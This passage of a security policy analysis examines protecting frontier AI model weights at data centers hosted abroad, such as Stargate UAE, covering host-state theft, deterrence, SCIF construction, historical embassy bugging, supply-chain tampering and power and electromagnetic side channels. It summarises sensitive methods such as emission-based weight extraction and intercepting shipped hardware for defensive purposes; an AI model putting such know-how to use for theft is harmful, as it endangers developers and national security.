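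Shah and Feldman's argument is convincing for rented space but much less so for a site built to SL5. All the published designs would rule out sharing a room with a Chinese company, and a developer with its own building can choose who else is inside. It has less control over the rest of the campus. If the owner leases the next building to a Chinese firm, the developer has to worry about side channels again, and the same contractors may maintain the cooling for both. Shah and Feldman give no example of a neighboring tenant stealing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no theft of weights by any route had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is only weak reassurance, since most intrusions by advanced state groups take years to come to light.

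Rules could reduce the danger from other tenants in a data center. A US rule from January 2025 limited where companies could store weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. Without it, they say, companies with frontier models should at least know who else is in the building.

A host's choice of suppliers can make stealing the weights easier or harder. Transformer reported that G42 has promised to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers and to avoid companies on the US export control list. That would close off one route to the weights, if G42 keeps the promise and extends it to subcontractors. But one company's promise doesn't cover all the infrastructure around a site. The Emirati telecom company e&, for example, has partnered with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

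### When the host helps to defend the site

A host country that wants more data centers has a reason to protect the ones it has. A theft at Stargate UAE would damage the Emirates' reputation with every other American developer. The Emirati security services also know local companies and officials better than an American guard force would, and may be the first to notice that a Chinese agent has approached a technician.

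Developers need information about threats, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they lack the classified intelligence that governments have. In the US, American agencies can warn a developer and investigate a suspect. Pilz told Transformer that he thinks China would find theft easier abroad, partly because the US would have more limited means to investigate and prevent it. FBI agents can search an apartment in Texas with a warrant, but in Abu Dhabi they would have to ask the Emirati authorities. A willing host government could provide much of the help that American agencies could not.

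A developer can reinforce a data center's roof, but only a government can provide some kinds of protection, such as air defense. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Brookings warns that even a site with air defenses may not withstand a sustained attack by cheap drones, and that no agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety.

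To protect the site well, the host's counterintelligence officers would want to know who works there, how the alarms function and where the critical machines are, but a thief would want the same information. Sharing it gives a developer better protection from China and less from the host. Both dangers can exist at once because people within one government have different interests. For example, the air force may be defending the building while an official in another ministry is selling access to it.

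### Whether "impossible" is the right word

Top security levels are unattainable at an offshore site if the host state will accept any consequences to get the weights and if having the machines is enough to extract them. The host can then surround the building, arrest the guards and take as long as it likes to open the hardware. The developer cannot send reinforcements without starting an international crisis.

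Weights on an encrypted drive are useless without the key, and at SL5 RAND calls for a key policy that leaves no other way to recover a lost key. A developer with another copy of the model at home can destroy the keys abroad without losing the model. The weights are most vulnerable when a chip decrypts them for use. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, so a developer cannot assume that today's chips would protect the weights from someone with a laboratory and plenty of time. With better hardware, a state that seized the building might not get the weights.

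The first condition is stricter than SL5, which does not require that a site be impossible to breach. The United States could seize a data center in Texas if it were willing to accept any consequences, yet nobody concludes that SL5 is impossible there. Seizing a building on its own territory would take a host state only a few trucks of soldiers and cost far less than the $1 billion that an OC5 operation may spend. Political consequences restrain the host, and RAND in effect counted these when it scored attackers' willingness. RAND's method therefore allows an assessment to include deterrence, but a site that depends on deterrence is less secure than one the host could not break into even if it tried.

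The claim that top security levels are unattainable offshore is closer to the truth for the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which covers sabotage as well as theft. No lock or chip can keep a data center running if the host state decides to shut it down. The developer could restore the model from a copy elsewhere, but it would lose the use of the computers.

### When deterrence works

A simple calculation shows what deterrence depends on. It is illustrative, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose a host tries to steal weights if

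p × V > d × C

where p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the value of the weights to the host, d is the chance of detection, and C is the cost of being caught. That cost would include lost investment, lost access to American chips and damaged relations with Washington. V and C are in the same arbitrary units.

| Situation | p | V | d | C | Expected gain (p × V) | Expected cost (d × C) | Result |
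|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 0.4 | 100 | 0.05 | 300 | 40 | 15 | The host tries |
| Better monitoring | 0.4 | 100 | 0.3 | 300 | 40 | 90 | Deterred |
| Relations break down | 0.4 | 100 | 0.3 | 50 | 40 | 15 | The host tries |
| Relations break down, stronger hardware | 0.1 | 100 | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 15 | Deterred |
| Good relations, more valuable model | 0.4 | 300 | 0.3 | 300 | 120 | 90 | The host tries |

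In normal times, the developer in this example needs only a 13 percent chance of catching the host (40 divided by 300) to deter it. Tamper-evident seals and the developer's own cameras and guards might achieve that. After a rupture, when the US has already cut off the chips and investors have left, the host has much less to lose. The developer would then need to catch more than 80 percent of attempts, which is unrealistic against a state.

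In a rupture, hardware that is difficult to break into is more useful than monitoring, because p does not depend on diplomatic relations. In the example, the developer would have to push p below 0.15 before the crisis, since nobody will be able to install new chips during it.

Open seizure is certain to be detected, so d equals 1. If the penalty for detection is 300, seizure is never worthwhile, because even guaranteed success is worth only 100. If the penalty is 50, seizure is worthwhile once the chance of getting the weights exceeds one half. The generals in Myanmar were already overthrowing their own government when they sent soldiers into the data centers, so the disapproval of foreign companies probably added little to the penalty they faced.

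Deterrence depends on what the host believes about d, so alarms it doesn't know about won't deter theft, though they may catch a thief. Officials may not worry about being caught years later if they expect to have retired by then. A bribed technician weighs the risk of prison, and the host government may be the one threatening to imprison him. China has less of a relationship with the United States to lose, since the two are already rivals.

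The threat of punishment also has to be credible. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to depend on sites abroad, host countries will gain leverage over the US in diplomatic disputes, and moving the sites would be expensive. In the formula, that dependence lowers C. Washington can threaten to pull out if a tenth of a developer's computing is in Abu Dhabi, but if half of it is there, pulling out would hurt the developer about as much as the host. The UAE has its own commitments to the US, including a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. Which side depends more on the other could change several times while a data center is in use.

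### A close ally compared with a Gulf partner

A close ally such as Britain might have better hackers than a Gulf state, so its p could be higher. Its V is probably lower because an ally can get much of what it wants through cooperation, and its C is higher because getting caught would endanger a long-standing intelligence partnership. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 0.6, V is 30 and C is 500. The expected gain is 18, and the expected loss is 25 even at a 5 percent chance of detection, so the ally is deterred without special monitoring. The same chance of detection did not deter the Gulf host in the first row of the table.

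Comparing the risks of different host states depends on political judgments that a security engineer cannot test. An ally's courts and newspapers make it more likely that a theft would be exposed, and a change of government there is less likely to end the relationship. But Brookings points out that even close allies have their own laws and intelligence services, whose aims don't always match American ones. RAND's warning also applies beyond autocracies. Its examples of states gaining access to people's devices include US border officers who detained a NASA engineer returning from Chile and pressed him to let them search his work phone.

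For a Gulf state, C may be very high now, since its AI plans rely on American chips and it may also want American military protection. But C could fall quickly there, unlike in an allied country. A quarrel over Iran, oil or China might reduce it within months, while the data center would stay where it was. A developer choosing between a Gulf state and an ally would therefore want stronger hardware protection in the Gulf, even if it considered both governments equally friendly today.

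Several researchers think the host country makes a large difference. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that securing weights would be "significantly harder" if companies built abroad. Pilz thought it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models trained there. Both offered these judgments in interviews, without presenting an analysis, before the Stargate UAE deal existed. Shah and Feldman agree that spying is easier overseas, but they want the US to support secure data center hubs abroad, so they presumably think such sites can be made secure.

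Others put more weight on the terms of the deal. Tim Fist, who co-wrote an Institute for Progress report on AI and power supply, suggested to Transformer that the US could share computing power with other countries on condition that they accept security rules, and build an international oversight system around it. Brookings argues that none of the risks it describes necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable. It favors deciding which models and tasks can go to which countries based on who operates the site and how closely the host's aims match American ones.

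None of these people says that protecting weights abroad is impossible. They disagree about how much the right host and conditions can make up for the loss of control. Brookings does not yet have an answer, but it plans to publish a framework for comparing host countries by about May 2027.

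## Construction and customs: getting the building and hardware in place untampered

A data center is easiest to bug before it opens, when builders have access to the halls, machines are arriving in crates, and many of the planned alarms and guards are not yet in place. The host state issues the builders' work visas and inspects the crates at the port. The risk continues after opening because failed machines need replacement parts. The US government has faced these problems for decades at its embassies and bases.

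### American rules for secure rooms abroad

ICD 705 covers rooms that the US government calls SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The detailed building rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). One chapter covers SCIFs abroad under an ambassador's authority, and another covers other SCIFs abroad, such as those on military bases. The 2021 revision changed only a later chapter. According to the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, the 2021 version was still the baseline after an official memo of May 2026.

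Neither chapter binds a private company. Thiergart and colleagues draw on ICD 705 for their SL5 rooms and let the developer's own security chief approve each one, but they don't specify whether the overseas chapters apply. Those chapters are still the closest thing to official guidance on building a secure room in another country.

The construction rules depend on how the State Department rates the threat of technical spying in each city. Whatever the rating, American citizens and firms must do the general construction, although on a military base the approving official may let foreigners do it. Finishing work, such as closing up walls and painting, must be done by Americans with a Secret clearance where the threat is low or medium, and a Top Secret clearance where it is higher. Workers from countries with a "critical" rating may not take part, so a host country with that rating could not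 supply any labor.

Construction surveillance technicians, who have Top Secret clearances and training in the building trades, watch the uncleared workers. In higher-threat countries, they start when work begins on the areas next to the SCIF. Uncleared workers may lay the main utility lines, but technicians watch the points where the lines enter and the filling of the trenches. American guards control the entrances, and local guards may search people and bags only under an American's supervision. Even so, the US government depends on the host country for some information. It takes workers' fingerprints only where local law allows, and checks foreign workers against the host's police files.

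Materials need as much protection as the site. Americans with clearances may pick up to 35 percent of the materials at random from general building stock in lower-threat countries and 25 percent elsewhere, or more if they can inspect each item. Random selection makes bugging less reliable but doesn't prevent it. If a team takes a quarter of a stock, it has a one-in-four chance of picking a single altered item, and about a three-in-four chance of picking at least one if five are altered.

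When materials can't be inspected on site, buyers may get them locally only by picking them off the shelf, without warning the supplier or revealing what they are for. Otherwise the materials come from the US or another secure place, either with a courier who keeps them in sight or in a container with hidden devices that reveal tampering. If the courier loses sight of them for too long or the container shows signs of tampering, the materials may not be used in a SCIF. On site, everything "from bags of screws to entire air handlers" stays in guarded storage until the builders need it, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*.

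According to the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2013), SCIFs overseas may cost significantly more, mainly because of the rules on who may design and build them. An embassy has to follow these rules for a few rooms or floors, but an SL5 data center would have to follow them for most of the building, because every machine on the protected network is in a SCIF.

Unlike the US government, a private developer cannot grant security clearances, and it would have to ask the host country for visas for an American construction crew. The military builds abroad under status-of-forces and other agreements with the host, according to the 2023 successor to the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2013). A company would have to negotiate its own agreements.

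### The embassy building in Moscow

The United States learned in Moscow the risk of letting the host country build the structure. In 1972, it agreed with the Soviet Union that each would put up a new embassy in the other's capital. Under the terms described in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country did the site work, foundation and structure with its own materials. Its workers also installed the other systems, under American supervision and with materials the Americans chose. The agreement left only the interior finishing of the top four floors entirely to the Americans.

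The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* quotes Robert Lamb, the State Department's security chief, telling Congress in 1987 that "We knew the Soviets were going to bug us" and that the department had a strategy for finding the devices. The cornerstone of the Moscow embassy was laid in 1979, and American investigators confirmed signs of bugging in 1982, but construction continued until August 1985. By then the Soviets had built in so many devices that some American experts called the building nothing but a giant microphone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*.

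The State Department first expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million. By 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million, partly because of poor Soviet materials, design corrections and security upgrades, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors. That September, a congressman told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that removing the devices and meeting security standards would cost about $90 million. A year later, security and engineering studies convinced President Reagan that the building had to be demolished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*. GAO's *Reconstruction of U.S. Embassy, Moscow* estimated that demolishing and rebuilding it would cost $270 million, mostly for security, and warned that this might be too low.

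The head of the KGB gave the American ambassador the plans for the bugging. The United States kept the lower floors and had American crews build new secure floors on top. The building opened in 2000, 27 years after the project began. Careful construction can therefore work even in a hostile capital, but here it required replacing part of the host's work at great expense.

The arrangement at Stargate UAE resembles the one in Moscow because G42, a local company, is building the cluster. Unless someone the developer trusts watched G42's builders pour the concrete, hidden devices would be very hard to rule out now.

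The danger is smaller than in Moscow, though, because the devices there were meant to overhear people, while a device in a data center's columns would have to pick up emissions from the machines or draw information from the power lines. A developer could accept the host's concrete and use its own crew and materials to build a shielded room inside it. This would probably protect the weights much better than interior finishing protected the embassy, but the shield would be weakest where power and cooling lines pass through it.

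### What happened to the typewriters

Customs officers can lawfully hold, open, X-ray and sample a shipment to catch smugglers and collect duty. An intelligence service that wants to alter the goods needs only a technician in the customs warehouse and some time without the owner present.

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), an official NSA history, describes how the Soviet Union probably did this to American typewriters. According to the Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, France warned the US after finding a bug in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in 1983. In February 1984, President Reagan approved Project Gunman, a secret plan to replace nearly all the plug-in equipment in the US embassy there and examine the old equipment at NSA headquarters in Maryland.

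About 25 people examined the equipment, six days a week, and compared X-rays of each item with those of known standard items. One evening in July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning, his colleagues argued over whether he had found a bug, because some typewriters had memory that could explain the extra circuits.

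Investigators found 16 bugs in typewriters, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The devices sensed the movement of the arms that turned the typing ball and worked out which letter the typist had struck. They sent the text by radio in short bursts, hidden among the signals of television stations. A skilled technician could install one in half an hour. The first had arrived in 1976, so the Soviets had been reading some embassy documents for about eight years.

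Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters. American inspectors had missed them in 1978, when a technician X-rayed typewriters at the embassy but checked only the motors and power parts because he assumed that any bug would draw power there. The bugs of that time ran on batteries. X-rays are much less useful when an inspector checks only the places where he expects to find a bug.

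NSA staff X-rayed and dismantled each replacement item before shipping and recorded any oddities for later comparison. They coated components so that tampering would show, used plastic bags the Soviets could not copy, and put microscopic marks on the staples. Two couriers accompanied the equipment to Germany, where Americans guarded it until it flew on to Moscow. Burlap wrapping marked it as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. About 10 tons of equipment got into the embassy this way, even though the Soviets turned off the elevator. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with any of it.

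States other than the host can also tamper with a delivery. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document that Edward Snowden had leaked. It described how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets abroad, took them to a secret location, installed devices that reported back to the agency, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. Photographs showed staff opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. A buyer's vigilance at the port of arrival would not have stopped this, because the equipment was altered before it arrived.

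Data centers in Texas face that risk too, because most AI hardware comes through factories in Asia. Building in Abu Dhabi adds a risk on the last leg of the journey, when the host country's officials have lawful control over the goods.

### How much hardware a site receives

No published source gives the number of deliveries to an AI data center, but a rough estimate can assume 2 kilowatts of site power per AI chip and racks similar to Nvidia's Blackwell models. Each rack holds 72 chips in 18 servers and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. The estimate also assumes three network cables per chip, with a transceiver (a small plug-in part that turns electrical signals into light) at each end. The replacement rates, 5 percent a year for servers and 2 percent for transceivers, are guesses.

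| | 200 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Racks | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| Servers | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Weight of the racks | 1,900 tonnes | 9,400 tonnes |
| Network cables | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Transceivers | 600,000 | 3 million |
| Servers replaced each year | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| Transceivers replaced each year | 12,000 | 60,000 |

The table leaves out pumps, transformers and other building equipment, as well as cables inside the racks, so the real numbers are higher. At these rates, the smaller site would replace about 36 servers and transceivers a day and the larger one about 180. This is broadly in line with the frequent failures that Guo and Tomlinson report.

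The racks for the first 200 megawatts weigh about 200 times as much as the equipment the NSA shipped to Moscow, and the racks for a gigawatt would weigh about 1,000 times as much. Racks that arrive fully assembled are fairly easy to guard, since 1,400 large crates can travel in a few escorted shipments. The thousands of small boxes that follow over the years are harder to guard, because each is cheap, urgent and easy to swap.

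Inspecting every piece of equipment is probably feasible. Suppose it takes half an hour to X-ray a server and compare the image with a reference, and two minutes to do the same for a transceiver. The initial equipment for a gigawatt would then take about 160,000 hours, or 80 people working for a year. At $500,000 per person, including their machines, this would cost $40 million, about 0.13% of the reported $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE's gigawatt. Cost is less likely to be the obstacle than a shortage of trustworthy inspectors who know what an unaltered server looks like inside.

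Sampling would be cheaper, but it is a weak defense against a thief who needs to alter only a few machines. The chips in each of these servers have about three-quarters of a terabyte of fast memory, so two altered servers could together expose all of a one-terabyte model. If inspectors check 5 percent of the servers, they have about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one of the two, assuming they always recognize an altered machine. Checking a quarter of the servers raises this to 44 percent.

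A developer can improve these odds by randomly choosing, after delivery, which servers will run its most valuable model. The thief would then have to alter more servers to be confident of reaching the weights. If it altered ten, a 5 percent sample would include at least one of them about 40 percent of the time. That risk would deter a host with a lot to lose from being caught, but not one whose relations with Washington had already collapsed.

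### What each defense misses

Diplomatic cargo worked for the NSA because customs officers could not open it. A private company's servers have no such protection, since diplomatic bags may carry only diplomatic documents and articles for official use. The developer would need a special agreement with the host country, or the developer's home government would have to own the shipment and perhaps run the site. Seals cannot protect against tampering that happened before they were applied, so it would probably be safest to send the hardware from the factory to an inspection center in the home country first. The State Department built such a center in 1988, after Gunman, to inspect and package office equipment for its posts abroad. This would add cost and delay, and the developer would still have to trust the factory.

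Tamper-evident packaging shows that someone opened a box, but customs officers may open boxes lawfully, so a broken seal doesn't distinguish a routine check from an attack. If the developer follows the SCIF rule and rejects anything suspicious, the host can trigger a rejection just by opening a box. At roughly $3 million a rack, opening 14 of the 1,400 racks would put more than $40 million of equipment in doubt. If the developer accepts opened boxes, the seals are useless. The developer can avoid both problems by having its own staff attend every customs inspection and reseal the crates, but this requires the host's cooperation.

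Seals also depend on the people who use them. In 1984, an NSA chemist visited an American warship and asked the officer in charge of its encryption keys how he stored them. The officer had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, and said the plastic bags the canister came in were good for storing fish bait. Similarly, a technician who has to replace 180 parts a day may not examine every staple under a microscope.

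Inspection on arrival can reveal added components like the ones in the typewriters, especially if inspectors compare each item with detailed images from the factory. It is much less likely to reveal a change inside a chip or in the firmware, the built-in software that starts a device. Manufacturers also change parts between batches, so harmless differences will be common, as the NSA found in Moscow, where the equipment often did not match its diagrams. Inspectors who see hundreds of harmless differences may learn to ignore them. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection, tamper detection and tests for counterfeit parts, but their draft leaves the developer to work out how to do this for an entire data center.

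Identity keys in the chips would close part of this gap. Each AI chip would carry a secret key from the factory and use it to prove to the developer that it was genuine and running approved firmware. A copy would fail this test, but a host could still keep the genuine chip and add something to the circuit board, power supply or cable next to it. The Gunman typewriters were genuine IBM machines, so an identity key would have verified them despite the bugs inside.

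An implant also has to get its information out. The typewriter bugs used radio, which shielding around the racks should block, and a hardware cap on outbound data would slow any implant that used the network. A thief could instead have the implant save the weights to hidden storage and wait for the part to fail. If the developer then sends the part back to the manufacturer for repair, customs officers will see it again on its way out. The developer would do better to destroy on site any machine that has handled weights, even though doing so might void the warranty.

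Spare parts are easier to protect when they are shipped in bulk. Buying a year's supply of spare servers in advance for a 200-megawatt site would tie up about $200 million, but they could come in one guarded shipment instead of hundreds of small ones. The developer would then need a secure warehouse beside the data center, with guards it trusts. With these spares in storage, the site could also keep running longer if the host country delayed its imports.

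## Electricity, cooling, surrounding land and emergencies under the host's control

Even a data center that has passed every inspection needs electricity, cooling and a fire brigade. At an offshore site, the host state or a company close to it usually provides all three and may also own the surrounding land. The host can use this position to collect information that leaks from the building, get people inside, or pressure the developer by interrupting supplies.

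### What the electricity meter reveals

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate in step and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting it at a whole facility's meter. In simulations, two readings a second for five minutes were enough to identify at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

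The method is meant for inspectors who want to check compliance with an AI agreement without trusting the data center's operator. A host's power company could use it the same way. The evidence is still thin, because the data came from a mathematical model rather than a real facility, and other machinery with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

A developer could disguise training by varying the work in each step. In small experiments, this took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result, and a simulated day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. Using batteries to smooth the power draw before it reaches the meter would probably be cheaper. In the simulation, power falls by about 30 percent during each pause, so a 200-megawatt site would swing by up to 60 megawatts. Filling a half-second dip of that size takes only about 8 kilowatt-hours, although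 the batteries must deliver it at 60 megawatts. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem, so a developer may have to pay for smoothing anyway.

The pattern of power use over time can also hint at what is running. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements from GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), shows that this pattern varies with the model, the hardware and the settings used to serve customers. A host could use these hints to time a theft for when the most valuable model is running.

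The host could not read the weights from the electricity meter. At two readings per second, and assuming 16 bits per reading, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 8,000 years even if every bit carried information about the weights, which is far from true. The host could install a faster meter, but power supplies blur quick changes, and the meter would measure the combined draw of about 100,000 chips. Finer detail requires a sensor inside the racks. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe clamped around one GPU's power cables took 10 million readings a second. Even that probe only distinguished training from other work, with 97 percent accuracy.

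### What emissions reveal

Chips also give off electromagnetic radiation that depends on the data they process. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a GPU's magnetic emissions to work out the structure of the network running on it. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered the weights of a network on a small GPU.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (March 2026) extracted weights from the specialized matrix units that large models rely on. They placed a probe right at the chip of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer whose chip has no metal cover. The network they attacked had two layers with 32 small filters each. The attacker has to know the inputs. For each possible value of a weight, he predicts how much energy the chip would use, then picks the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. Because a network uses each weight many times, he can combine measurements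 and needs fewer of them.

This falls far short of stealing a frontier model, which may have trillions of weights spread over many chips running at once. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that the size of such models makes extraction hard, but point out that a thief who already has the base model needs only the small set of weights that a later adjustment changed. The need to know the inputs is also a weaker obstacle at a site like Stargate UAE, where the host's own agencies would be customers and could choose the inputs they send.

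Horvath and colleagues also found that the signal from a desktop graphics card running a language model can be measured through glass from 100 centimeters away. They studied whether this signal reveals details such as the number of tokens generated, and ran what they call an exploratory proof of concept to test whether it leaks weights. No published work appears to show anyone recovering a whole large model from emissions at any distance.

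Encryption keys are a more realistic target. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier attacks on AES, a standard encryption method, that used emissions beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. An AES key has at most 256 bits, about 30 billion times fewer than a one-terabyte model has. If customs officers had already copied an encrypted drive, the host would need only the key. The equipment that handles keys should therefore have at least as much shielding as the AI chips.

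### Shielding and the land next door

TEMPEST protection combines shielded rooms, filters on the cables that enter them, and control of the surrounding area. American rules call this area the inspectable space and define it as the space around the equipment where spying on its emissions is impractical, or where the defender has legal authority to find and remove a spy's devices. In Abu Dhabi, that authority would belong to the Emirati state, so a developer that noticed a suspicious van across the road would have to rely on the local police, who might be operating the van themselves.

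Good shielding makes the distance to the fence less important. In open air, the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so the 100-decibel shielding in the draft SL5 standard weakens emissions as much as moving the listener from 1 meter to 100 kilometers away. If the host's land begins 20 meters from the wall instead of 100, the signal at the boundary is 25 times stronger, but this is a small change compared with the ten-billion-fold reduction from the shielding.

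That comparison assumes that the shield works as designed. Door seals wear out, technicians drill holes, and a badly filtered power cable can carry signals out of the room. Distance helps when the shield has such a gap, but a developer that doesn't control the land outside can't rely on it. The host can also leave a receiver next door for years and average out the noise, while a foreign agent in a van has to leave before someone notices him. A developer could lease a strip of empty land around the site and regularly test the shield from there.

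### Fires, inspections and power cuts

An emergency gives the host's staff a lawful reason to enter. On March 1, 2026, objects struck one of Amazon's UAE data centers and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power supply and the generators, according to the public event log of Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026). About five hours after the impact, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

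Nothing suggests that these firefighters did anything but their job. But a host that wanted to get into a data center could stage a gas leak or schedule a sprinkler inspection, and refusing entry would be dangerous and probably illegal. Even under the American rules for SCIFs, medical crews may enter in an emergency without clearances, with an escort where practical. After a fire at the US embassy in Moscow in 1991, American newspapers reported that KGB officers had entered among the firefighters.

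A power cut on its own does little to expose the weights. Memory chips lose their contents soon after the power goes off, and the copies on the drives can't be read without the key. The danger comes afterward, when thousands of machines restart, some need repairs, and outside contractors arrive. Tampering is harder to notice then, because hundreds of machines have genuine faults.

Automatic erasure removes much of this risk. The site deletes its keys if someone opens a sealed room, if the power fails for more than a few minutes, or if the guards press a button. The encrypted weights stay on the drives, and the developer sends a new key from home after checking the machines. The equipment costs little, but the host can easily stop the work by cutting the power or opening a room. If outsiders have been in the halls of a 200-megawatt site, the developer may want to X-ray all 25,000 servers before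 trusting them again. At half an hour each, that would take 80 inspectors about a month. Dividing the site into sealed rooms with separate keys would limit the check to the rooms that someone entered.

### What independence from the grid costs

The UAE's recent power projects give an idea of what a gigawatt of power costs. The National reports that the 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers at Al Dhafra has $980 million in financing, about 3 percent of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE's gigawatt. A solar project with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which will deliver a gigawatt around the clock, costs $6.1 billion, or about 20 percent. State-backed companies own both projects, so neither makes the site independent of the host.

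The table gives estimates of what similar equipment would cost if the developer owned it. They assume that batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, which is a guess, and that a liter of diesel generates 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

| Way to keep the whole site running | 200 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries for 15 minutes, while generators start | $10 million | $50 million |
| Batteries for 24 hours | $1 billion | $5 billion |
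| Gas plant of the same size | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Diesel for one week | 8.4 million liters (240 tanker trucks) | 42 million liters (1,200 tanker trucks) |

On-site generation gives the developer days or weeks to negotiate or shut down in an orderly way, but it does not make a site independent of the host for long. Gas arrives through the host's pipelines and diesel arrives on its roads. Enough solar panels for a gigawatt would cover more land than the whole 26-square-kilometer campus, so they could not fit inside a guarded fence.

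Protecting the weights during a power cut takes far less electricity than keeping the chips running. Cameras, locks, alarms and the guards' equipment might need 1 megawatt. Running them for a week would take about 42,000 liters of diesel, a little more than one truckload. A developer that cares mainly about theft can let the chips shut down and spend its money on backup power for the security equipment.

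A cooling failure leaves less time to respond than a power cut does. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. If the pumps stopped while a 1.4-tonne rack kept drawing 120 kilowatts, its temperature would rise by roughly 10 degrees Celsius a minute, so the chips would have to shut down almost at once. Backup pumps and a closed water loop guard against short interruptions. Attacks on cooling and power controls leave less evidence of who acted than physical strikes do, so a host could pass one off as a fault.

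### Cutting the power as pressure

After part of Turkey's military attempted a coup on July 15, 2016, the government, an American ally, cut commercial power to Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces share, and closed the airspace around it. The plotters had used tanker aircraft from the base. Independent analysts estimated that underground vaults at Incirlik held about 50 American nuclear bombs, which Washington neither confirmed nor denied. The Pentagon said that its facilities were running on internal power and that the outage had not affected operations, although the airspace closure briefly stopped American flights. The outage lasted about a week, and Turkish authorities detained the base's Turkish commander.

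The Turkish government was acting against the plotters, not trying to reach the bombs. There is no public report that anyone tried to reach them, and the Americans had their own guards, generators and locks. The case is therefore mildly encouraging about secrecy at a foreign site but less so about continuous operation. A host can interrupt supplies for reasons unrelated to its guest, and a large data center needs far more electricity than an air base.

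If a gigawatt of computing costs $30 billion and lasts five years, each day without power wastes about $16 million. A host could threaten to cut the power to win better terms or a say in which models run at the site. Under that pressure, a developer might agree to an inspection it would otherwise refuse, putting the secrecy of the weights at risk. The best protection is spare computing capacity elsewhere, because a developer that can move its customers within hours has less reason to give in.

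### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Utilities and land also become targets when the host is drawn into a war. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. According to AWS, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Several Emirati banks and the delivery platform Careem reported disruptions.

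AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. In Bahrain, the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

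A model developer that keeps a copy of the weights in its home country would lose months of service in a similar strike. Destroying a server also makes the weights on it harder to steal. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on that claim. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, although the strikes may have affected other data.

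### Who holds the damaged machines

A strike can put secrecy at risk even after the fire is out, because firefighters, police, bomb disposal teams and salvage crews all have reasons to enter the ruins, and most of them work for the host. The developer's guards may have to leave if there is an unexploded weapon in the building. AWS wrote that to recover, it had to coordinate with local authorities and carefully assess whether its operators would be safe. In its public updates, AWS did not say who had custody of the damaged machines during those months.

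Data that AWS failed to restore may still be recoverable. Repairing a cloud service requires whole systems to work again, but an intelligence service might need only fragments from a few drives. Encryption is therefore the main defense, and the keys should never be stored on the same machines as the data. Because an attack may burn the alarms and erasure circuits or cut their power, it is safer to delete the keys when an attack seems likely than to rely on the hardware to do it afterward. Anyone who opens a machine that survived intact can also try to attack its chips directly.

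The developer should also agree in advance on who owns the wreckage, who guards it and where its staff can destroy it. Accounting for every drive after a fire is difficult, since a missing one may have melted or been stolen. No such agreement has been made public for Stargate UAE.

### Dispersing and burying the campus

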